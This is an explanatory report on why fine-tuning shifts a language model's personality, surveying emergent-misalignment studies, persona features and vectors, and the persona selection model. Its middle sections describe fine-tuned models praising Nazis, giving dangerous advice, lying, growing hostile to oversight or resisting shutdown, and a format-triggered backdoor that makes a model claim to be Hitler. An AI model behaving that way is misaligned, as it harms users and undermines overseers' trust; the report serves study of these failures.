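# Why fine-tuning shifts a language model's personality, and whether architecture or training is to blame

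## What is a chat model's personality, and what does fine-tuning change?

A chat model is a large language model, a program that generates text one piece at a time, which its developers have trained further to answer questions and follow requests. Two chat models can give the same correct answer in different styles. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring such differences, gives an example in which several models all spell out the acronym HTTP correctly. The ChatGPT version of OpenAI's GPT-4o uses more bold type and emojis than the version OpenAI offers to programmers, and a Google Gemini model writes at greater length. Formatting is a superficial difference, but a model may also tend to flatter, refuse, hedge or give reckless advice. People usually mean these steadier tendencies when they talk about a model's personality. Fine-tuning, the further training of an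 existing model, can change them along with the skill the trainers intended to change.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is a neural network made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The network's *weights* are the strengths of its connections, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The *activations* are the numbers the layers compute from a particular text, so they differ with every sentence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most leading models share the same overall design, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each step.

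Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. For example, a base model asked about France's capital may add the same question about Germany's, because that extends the pattern (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A base model has no settled personality, since predicting the whole corpus means imitating everyone in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author with a large cast of characters, from which later training selects and refines one, the Assistant.

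That later training is called *post-training*, and it has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers supply questions with example answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. The model now answers the question about France with "The capital of France is Paris." The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that only the answer counts towards the error.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then does the scoring. Lambert contrasts two replies to a user who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, one opening with "You'll be fine" and the other with "That sounds really stressful". If raters prefer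 the second, training pushes the model towards warmth. The scores can also come from an automatic check. For example, a model asked for 347 × 28 gets one point for 9,716 and none for any other number.

Imitation dictates the words one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). A reward only ranks finished answers, and so it reinforces whatever manner happens to score well, whether or not anybody asked for that manner. Trainers therefore usually limit how far the model may move. They look for the weights that maximise

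average reward − β × D(new model ‖ reference model)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the one that entered this stage of training. The number β sets the price of moving. A large β holds the model near its starting point, and a small one leaves it free to chase reward. The second term is the *KL penalty*.

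Developers combine these steps, in sequences that have grown longer over time. As Lambert recounts, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly 10,000 worked examples, then human comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement on 31,000. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model first by imitation, then by large-scale reinforcement on reasoning problems, then by imitation again on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning problems, and finally by reinforcement that mixed checked answers with preference scores. In several of the newest recipes, developers train a separate specialist model for each skill, then train one final model to learn from all of them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nine specialists. A trait in a finished model could have come from any of these steps.

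Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to a weight matrix. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA of rank 16, meaning that the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, trains about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. This makes training cheaper, so LoRA is popular for experiments. Its effect on behaviour still counts as a change in the weights, because the added product alters what each layer computes for every input.

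### Measuring a persona

A model's answers about its own personality are a poor guide to its behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits peculiar to language models, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The self-descriptions were very stable. But when 151 people rated samples of the same models' writing, the correlation between self-description and rating averaged only 0.09 across five traits, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the raters judged it much more guarded than average.

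*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines a *persona* as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a brief description can capture, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". The researchers measure a persona as the share of all answers sampled from a model in one domain that show the trait. A second language model classifies each answer as showing the trait, not showing it, or being too incoherent or repetitive to count. The researchers discard the evaluation if a quarter or more of the answers fall into the last group, which is sensible because incoherent answers are not evidence of a new personality.

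Under this definition, a change counts as a personality shift only if it appears outside the domain of the training data. Suppose that trainers fine-tune a model on dangerous medical advice and ask it 200 questions about home repairs before and after. If the judge marks 2 answers as unsafe before the training and 60 after it, the rate has risen from 1 to 30 per cent. That is a personality shift, because the training data didn't cover home repairs. A rise on medical questions alone would show only that the model had learned to give the kind of advice it was trained on.

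The measurement then depends on the judge. In *PERSONA* (2026), which is about adjusting a model's traits while it runs, three human experts and an LLM judge scored trait strength in 200 answers picked to span the full range, and their scores correlated at 0.91 on average. Contreras found only moderate agreement between people and judges (0.51). The two figures probably do not conflict, because Contreras was ranking whole models on ordinary requests, where the differences are subtler, and the human ratings were noisy. A judge that reliably distinguishes a reckless answer from a careful one may still be poor at ranking two fairly cautious models. In Contreras's data, the judges' verbosity ratings also followed word count much more closely than the human ratings did (0.87 against 0.44). A jump from 1 to 30 per cent is therefore good evidence of a shift, but a change from 10 to 13 per cent is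 much weaker evidence.

### Four kinds of factual failure

Complaints that a model has become "less factual" conflate at least four faults. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date was a *false statement*. Giving it was also a *failure to abstain*, because the chatbot could have said "I don't know". If the chatbot had stated 95 per cent confidence each time, that would have been *poor calibration*. If the user had suggested a date and the chatbot had agreed in order to please, that would have been *sycophancy*.

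*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not be a random guess. The model may be repeating a popular misconception or contradicting a document the user supplied. Sometimes an answer marked wrong is actually right but missing from the test's answer key.

Abstention needs its own measurement because accuracy hides it. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

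| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of everything not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it also gives wrong answers almost three times as often. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's figures using the definition of "hallucination rate" from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI itself uses the term for the overall share of wrong answers, so hallucination rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

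The split between knowing a lot and recognising the limits of that knowledge persists in current models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that deducts marks for wrong answers but not for abstaining. In its latest edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the share right minus the share wrong, the model answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 per cent it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, 8 per cent.

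Whether a model abstains can even depend on the wording of the question. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist. Six models invented something 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what such a concept means, but answered wrongly only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it exists. The models that most often declined to explain nonexistent concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

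Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of them are right. A well-calibrated model can still know very little. It can also have accurate internal probabilities but never abstain, because it was trained to always give its best guess.

Sycophancy differs from the other faults because it is a response to what the user wants. A model may get a question right when someone asks it neutrally and wrong when the user has already stated an opinion, so this persona trait is one way a change of character can reduce accuracy. Often, though, no checkable fact is at stake. In a spring 2026 analysis that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to assess whether the model was willing to push back, held its position under challenge and kept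 praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

### Changes that last and changes that do not

A model can change character without any training. Developers usually start a conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions the user does not see. One of Lambert's examples reads: "You are a friendly chatbot who always responds in the style of a pirate." This line doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting it removes the pirate style. A model can also drift from its usual manner during a long conversation, as the accumulated text shifts its activations. Starting a new conversation undoes the drift.

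Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the new character is present from the first message of every conversation. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes "character training", in which companies deliberately use ordinary post-training methods to give a model a stable base persona, and reports that this holds up better than prompting. This report is about unplanned shifts. Researchers detect them by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning in new conversations, with the same system prompt or none.

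### Training, architecture and the test of blame

"Training" is too coarse an explanation because it combines three choices that trainers can make separately. The *data* is the set of examples or prompts the model sees. The *objective* is what counts as success, such as imitating a given answer, scoring well on a reward model or passing a check, with or without a KL penalty. The *method* is how the weights are updated, including whether trainers update all of them or use a LoRA, whether they change every layer or a few, how large the steps are and how long training lasts. *Architecture* is the design of the network itself, its layers, attention, routing and memory. The line between method and architecture is a little fuzzy. LoRA, for instance, adds matrices to the network, but it belongs with method because trainers can add them to nearly any design.

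Researchers can test whether architecture or training causes a personality shift by changing one while holding the other fixed. Lambert mentions a comparison of this kind, though it concerns test scores rather than personality. The Allen Institute for AI released its small OLMoE model in 2024, and later released a second version with new post-training and most of the pretraining unchanged. The architecture stayed the same, so the rise in the average score on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 came from training.

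Varying the architecture is harder. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the same data: four transformers and Falcon Mamba, a state-space model that uses a fixed-size running memory instead of attention. If Falcon Mamba shifts as the transformers do, attention isn't necessary for the shift. If it shifts differently, the cause may be the architecture or the pretraining, since each developer used its own corpus. A shift might also require both a certain kind of data and a certain kind of network, which only an experiment that tests several datasets on each of several architectures would reveal.

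Researchers can rarely run such tests on commercial models. Contreras's 25 models include transformers and Mamba–transformer hybrids, and both dense networks and mixtures-of-experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. They also come from 17 developers, each with its own way of training. If one model is more guarded than another, the cause could be the routing, the corpus or the preferences of the people who rated its answers, and the comparison can't separate these causes. Successive versions from a single company usually differ in several of these respects too, and Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not published full details of their training. Where a company sells fine-tuning as a service, outsiders can at least run half of the test by training the same model on new data. The other half would require pretraining two architectures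 on the same corpus. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the researchers who attempt this work with small models.

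## What personality shifts follow fine-tuning on a narrow task?

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not requested and the reply did not mention. The data contained no medicine, politics or history, yet the resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied when asked factual questions (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's group named this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment".

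### Insecure code and its two controls

The usual test for the effect is eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. They include how to make a quick buck, what the model thinks about gender roles, and what it would ask for if it had one wish. Researchers typically sample 100 answers to each question, and a second model judges them.

To check whether training on any kind of code might disturb a chat model, Betley's group also built two control datasets. One paired coding requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because its answers are the same as in the original experiment, so the change in character must have depended on what users asked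 for as well as on the insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues have since found a weakness in that control. They trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset with seven random seeds, and the usual questions still drew almost no harmful answers. But when they framed the same questions as part of preparing class materials, 7.1 per cent of the answers were harmful. With the same framing, models trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching data gave only 0.3 per cent. The teaching requests seem to have prevented the shift almost entirely in GPT-4o, but to have partly hidden it in GPT-4.1.

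Cues from the training data matter just as much in the original experiment. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed nine parts of insecure code with one part of ordinary helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were harmful, and fewer than 2.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's. When they added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer inside a Python string, the rates rose to 25.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 43.3 per cent for GPT-4.1. A harmful-answer rate for "insecure code" therefore means little without the model, the exact mixture of data and the wording of the test.

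### Bad advice in eight domains

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used training data closer to everyday use than insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They then generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each domain. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

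The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on each of these datasets and tested the resulting models on 44 prompts, many of them about health, dangerous activities or ways of making money. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power did not qualify on its own. They replaced incoherent answers with new samples, and read some of the high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned.

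Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the eight domains shifted the model, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to get money, a model trained only on bad car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Bad advice also had a larger effect than insecure code. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they generated the data and to the tendency of code-trained models to reply with more code, which the judge does not count as misaligned.

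Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the judge excluded as incoherent. Even so, subtle errors were clearly no safer, and a person checking a dataset is more likely to miss them.

Safety training made little difference to how much GPT-4o shifted after fine-tuning on wrong answers. A version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests shifted about as much as the ordinary one, so the shift can't simply be safety training wearing off. Before fine-tuning, that version scored 7 per cent on the misalignment test because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas. The corresponding versions of another OpenAI model did diverge under reinforcement fine-tuning.

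The researchers generated all of these wrong answers by telling a language model to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary human error may have less effect than the synthetic experiments suggest.

### Shifts without malice

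"Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors" (Betley et al., December 2025) showed that harmless data can change a model's character too. In each training example, a user asked for a species of bird and the assistant gave one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 took on a 19th-century persona that also appeared in its answers about other subjects. The effect was much weaker in an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and not significant in the small Qwen3-8B.

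Small models can learn the persona, however, if the training data also includes contrasting examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) put the name "Michael" before each request answered with an archaic bird name, and "James" or "Alice" before similar requests answered with names from the same book that are still current. They then asked general questions, such as how many states the US has or which diseases to worry about. After training on 600 archaic examples alone, at most 10.0 per cent of the answers to Michael sounded 19th-century. Adding 20,000 modern examples raised the figure to 71.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 77.3 per cent for Google's Gemma-3-4b, while answers to the other names stayed mostly modern. Because the networks and the archaic examples were the same in both conditions, a model's failure to learn a persona from one version of a dataset is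 poor evidence that its architecture protects it. The same model may learn the persona from another version.

In another experiment from the "Weird Generalization" paper, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers all used an unusual format. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training and asked the model its name in that format, it said "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions 11 per cent of the time, but behaved normally without the format.

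Until recently researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets, most of them built by hand. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). Their programs generated sets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on each, and looked for sets that read like ordinary training data but raised the rate of one of eight chosen behaviours. The behaviours included resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if in the 19th century. They found 6,575 such datasets. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

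Most of the side effects carried over to other models. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more models from the Qwen and Llama families on every dataset, 72 per cent of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. Machine-learning researchers who read the data struggled to predict the effects. They correctly picked an induced behaviour in 63 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

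These datasets came from a deliberate search, so their number is weak evidence of how often a normal fine-tuning set has such an effect. Many of the effects are modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. But such effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out after release to have made the model more dishonest.

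### How much the results vary

The effect of OpenAI's bad-advice data varies by model. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two smaller models on it, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Both showed almost no misalignment but did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers then kept the users' questions but had a model write the answers in an "evil" character. Training on these answers shifted both models strongly and left their MMLU scores nearly unchanged. This kind of fine-tuning can therefore affect a model's malice and its accuracy separately.

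*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to checkpoints saved at different points in one model's pretraining. Some checkpoints became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the shift changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. The checkpoints all shared the same architecture, so a difference in susceptibility between two models need not come from their architectures.

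Averaging over questions also hides variation. As Dubiński and colleagues raised the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data, the overall rate of harmful answers under the Python prompt rose steadily, but the rate for the question about the single wish did not. Repeated training runs showed that this was not due to chance.

The judge models also make errors. Clarke and colleagues hand-checked 220 Gemma answers that their judge had labelled 19th-century, and the main human rater found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5 per cent of them. These answers came from a separate set of training runs, but if the same proportion held for Gemma's 77.3 per cent, the true figure would be about 43 per cent, still much higher than the original 10 per cent or less.

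### Which kinds of misbehaviour rise together

A single misalignment rate also leaves open what kind of character the model has acquired. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore built EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately: abusive content, hostility to human oversight, dangerous content, discrimination, deception, hallucination, sycophancy and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It has 3,202 test items, and the researchers leave out any that fall within the domain of the training data. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each, using LoRA, and measured each change as

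shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that goes from 20 to 60 per cent of answers has a shift of 0.5, because it has covered half of the distance to 100 per cent. Averaged over the 13 datasets, the results for each model were:

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
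| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Size does not explain the ranking, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama shifted more than models a tenth as large. Qwen3.8-27B, which combines attention with state-space layers, barely shifted. Its architecture could be the reason, but Domingues and colleagues note that their LoRA left the state-space parts untouched, so the fine-tuning may just have been less able to change this model. They also trained only once on each combination of model and dataset, so the table does not show how much results vary between runs.

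The matched controls support the view that the content of the answers drives the shift. Training on good answers, nearly always to the same prompts, gave an average shift of −0.02, compared with 0.23 for bad answers. The exception was Ministral, which shifted by 0.28 after training on secure code. The secure-code set shares under 5 per cent of its prompts with the insecure set, and for this model some of the apparent effect of insecure code may come from fine-tuning on any code.

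Most of the eight behaviours rise together. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile, leaving mainly the differences between models. A single pattern, in which all eight behaviours increase at once, accounted for 77.5 per cent of the remaining variation. So a model that becomes more abusive than others after a given fine-tuning will usually also become more discriminatory and hallucinate more.

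The rise in hallucination directly links the shift in character to a loss of factual accuracy. On questions outside the training domain, hallucination scores rose by an average of 0.25 in models trained on bad answers and 0.03 in the controls. Lost ability explains little of this, because scores on three capability tests fell by only 1.4 percentage points on average. Sycophancy rose less, and unevenly: the models became more likely to tailor political answers to the user's stated affiliation, but did not back down noticeably more often when a user asked whether they were sure.

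Deception and CBRN help follow the common pattern least. CBRN help hardly increased in most models, while deception rose in every model, even Gemma-4-31B, where most other behaviours stayed nearly flat. The formula exaggerates the rise in Gemma-4-31B, which already denied known facts under pressure in about 70 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning. The actual increase was 12 percentage points. The usual eight questions also miss much of the change in deception. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the benchmark's behaviours, most often deception.

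Deception and CBRN help are also the behaviours on which the benchmark's two judges agreed least with a human annotator. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges averaged about 0.6 over all eight behaviours, but scored 0.44 and 0.36 on deception and 0.30 each on CBRN help. These figures are rough because they rest on about 22 answers per behaviour. Judging error may explain some of the apparent independence of these two behaviours. However, the gap between bad and good training answers was wider for deception than for any other behaviour, and judging error alone is unlikely to have produced it.

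## Why does narrow training change the whole personality?

A model fine-tuned on insecure code also starts to recommend crimes and deny facts, and most kinds of misbehaviour increase together. The fine-tuning is meant only to make insecure code more probable as an answer. The model could achieve that by learning to write bad code and changing nothing else, so an explanation has to account for why its other behaviour changes too.

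The leading explanation is that training changes which character the model plays. Other explanations are that harmful behavior spreads to whatever resembles the training data, that the model loses the ability to keep characters apart, or that it forgets its safety training. The character explanation has the most direct evidence, because researchers have located character traits in the model's activations and strengthened and weakened them.

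### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Raw activations are hard to interpret because each number is involved in many unrelated computations, so the team used a sparse autoencoder. This separate network rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries, called *features*, from a very large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

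The dictionary held 2.1 million features, which the autoencoder had learned from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. The team ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 test prompts, ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, and kept 1,000 candidates. A rise in activity doesn't show that a feature causes anything. So they *steered* the model with each candidate, which means changing the activations of one layer at every token:

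new activations = old activations + strength × feature direction

A positive strength turns the feature up, and a negative one turns it down. The team limited the strength so that at most 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. Turning up the ten features that stood out made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning them down made the fine-tuned models behave better.

The researchers named the strongest of the ten features the "toxic persona". It responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, and in chat logs it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safety training) that tell the model to play a role. Turning the feature up makes GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. The change in this one feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5 per cent of the training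 data was bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction. Turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors, while turning up the toxic persona produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. So "evil" is too simple a description of what these models become, and how much their accuracy suffers depends on the character they take on.

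In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search on four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, mockery and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning.

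As a check, the team steered three of the models with features picked at random from those that had risen most. These produced average misalignment rates of 0.2 per cent or less, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for the chosen features. The method still relies on human judgement, because the researchers chose candidates by reading their labels. Only a fifth of those candidates induced misalignment, and the size of a feature's rise did not predict how strongly it steered the model.

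### Traits as directions

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published a simpler method that needs no dictionary. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how it works. To find the direction for "evil", researchers write one prompt that brings the trait out and one that suppresses it. They collect answers to both and discard any that a judge finds incoherent or out of character. Then they subtract one average from the other:

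persona vector = mean activations (evil answers) − mean activations (harmless answers)

The subtraction cancels most of what the two sets share, such as topic and grammar. It leaves a direction that researchers can use for steering, just as they can use a feature.

According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's group found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to hallucinate. Models moved along the same vectors whether the trait came from a system prompt, examples in the conversation or fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that the distance a model moved along a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much of the trait it then showed, and that training on maths problems with invalid solutions was enough to make a model more evil.

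In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters more broadly. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations for each role, then found the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants, reviewers and analysts. The default assistant was almost at the professional end of that range, but near the middle on other directions.

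The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the default assistant's average activations and the average over all the role-played characters. Steering a model away from the assistant end of this axis made it more likely to fully adopt other identities. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant region. Their steering experiments involved no fine-tuning, but Vetter and colleagues provide evidence linking the assistant persona to the effects of fine-tuning. In a Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature associated with claims to be an assistant cut misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent.

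These directions exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues fed the same role-play text to the base version of Gemma 2 and found nearly identical main directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and could extract working persona vectors after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The traits may form even earlier, since the method only works once a model writes coherent text. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity with the final ones was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Humour, however, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

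Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text that might produce such traits. They ran a million web documents through their models and collected those that most activated the features they had shown to cause misalignment. The top documents included profiles of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic blog posts about politics. The documents came from a public corpus because the models' pretraining data is secret, so they only suggest where the features came from.

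Villainous documents produced less misalignment when used directly for fine-tuning than when turned into new questions and answers. When Vetter and colleagues matched the documents to user prompts, cleaned them up and fine-tuned on them, misalignment peaked at 4.6 per cent, in a run where about a third of the answers were incoherent. When they used questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4 per cent and the answers stayed mostly coherent. Questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0 per cent. Vetter and colleagues suggest as one explanation that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that a question with an answer does this more efficiently than an essay.

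They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style mattered. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on chemistry answers that people had posted to a question-and-answer site, and the model became broadly misaligned. This suggests that the format matters and shows that machine-written text is not necessary.

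### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call the general theory the *persona selection model*. It holds that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Training the model on a request and an answer should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

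A hypothetical calculation shows how little evidence this might take. Suppose the Assistant could be one of three characters, and the training data shows it writing insecure code that nobody asked for. Bayes' rule multiplies each character's probability by the chance that that character would write the code, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| Character | Before training | Chance of writing insecure code | After one example | After two examples |
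|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98% | 2% | 66% | 7% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 20% | 64% |
| Careless | 1% | 40% | 14% | 29% |

For "malicious" after two examples, the calculation is

0.01 × 0.6² / (0.98 × 0.02² + 0.01 × 0.6² + 0.01 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.64

If a malicious character would answer an unrelated question harmfully half the time, and the other two characters never would, then the two examples raise the expected rate of harmful answers to that question from 0.5 to 32 per cent.

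The same arithmetic applies to the teaching control described earlier, in which users asked for the vulnerable code. All three characters would nearly always comply with such a request. If each complies 95 per cent of the time, that factor cancels out and their probabilities don't change. Inoculation prompting, which adds such requests to harmful training data, relies on this logic.

The calculation only illustrates the idea. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in many small steps, does not keep a list of characters, and its result may not agree with Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version of the idea, in which fine-tuning only updates probabilities, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

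In one of their own tests, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the *user* flips a coin to choose between a task the Assistant prefers and one it avoids. The model continued the text with the side that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other side 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the base model stayed near fifty-fifty. A pure predictor would treat the coin as fair, so post-training had changed more than the model's picture of the Assistant.

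The theory does explain shifts that occur when the training data contains no examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although the training had included no German replies. The theory also implies that it matters whether a model "knows" that a training answer is false, because giving the answer would then suggest dishonesty rather than ignorance. Consistent with this, *Knowingly Wrong* reports that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment.

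### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

Gradient descent can change a model's whole character even when a narrower change would also fit the data. When a model is fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the broad solution is to give harmful answers to any question. The narrow solution is to give harmful answers only to medical questions and otherwise answer as before. The narrow solution requires everything the broad one does, plus a condition, and learning that condition doesn't improve the fit to the training data because every example is medical.

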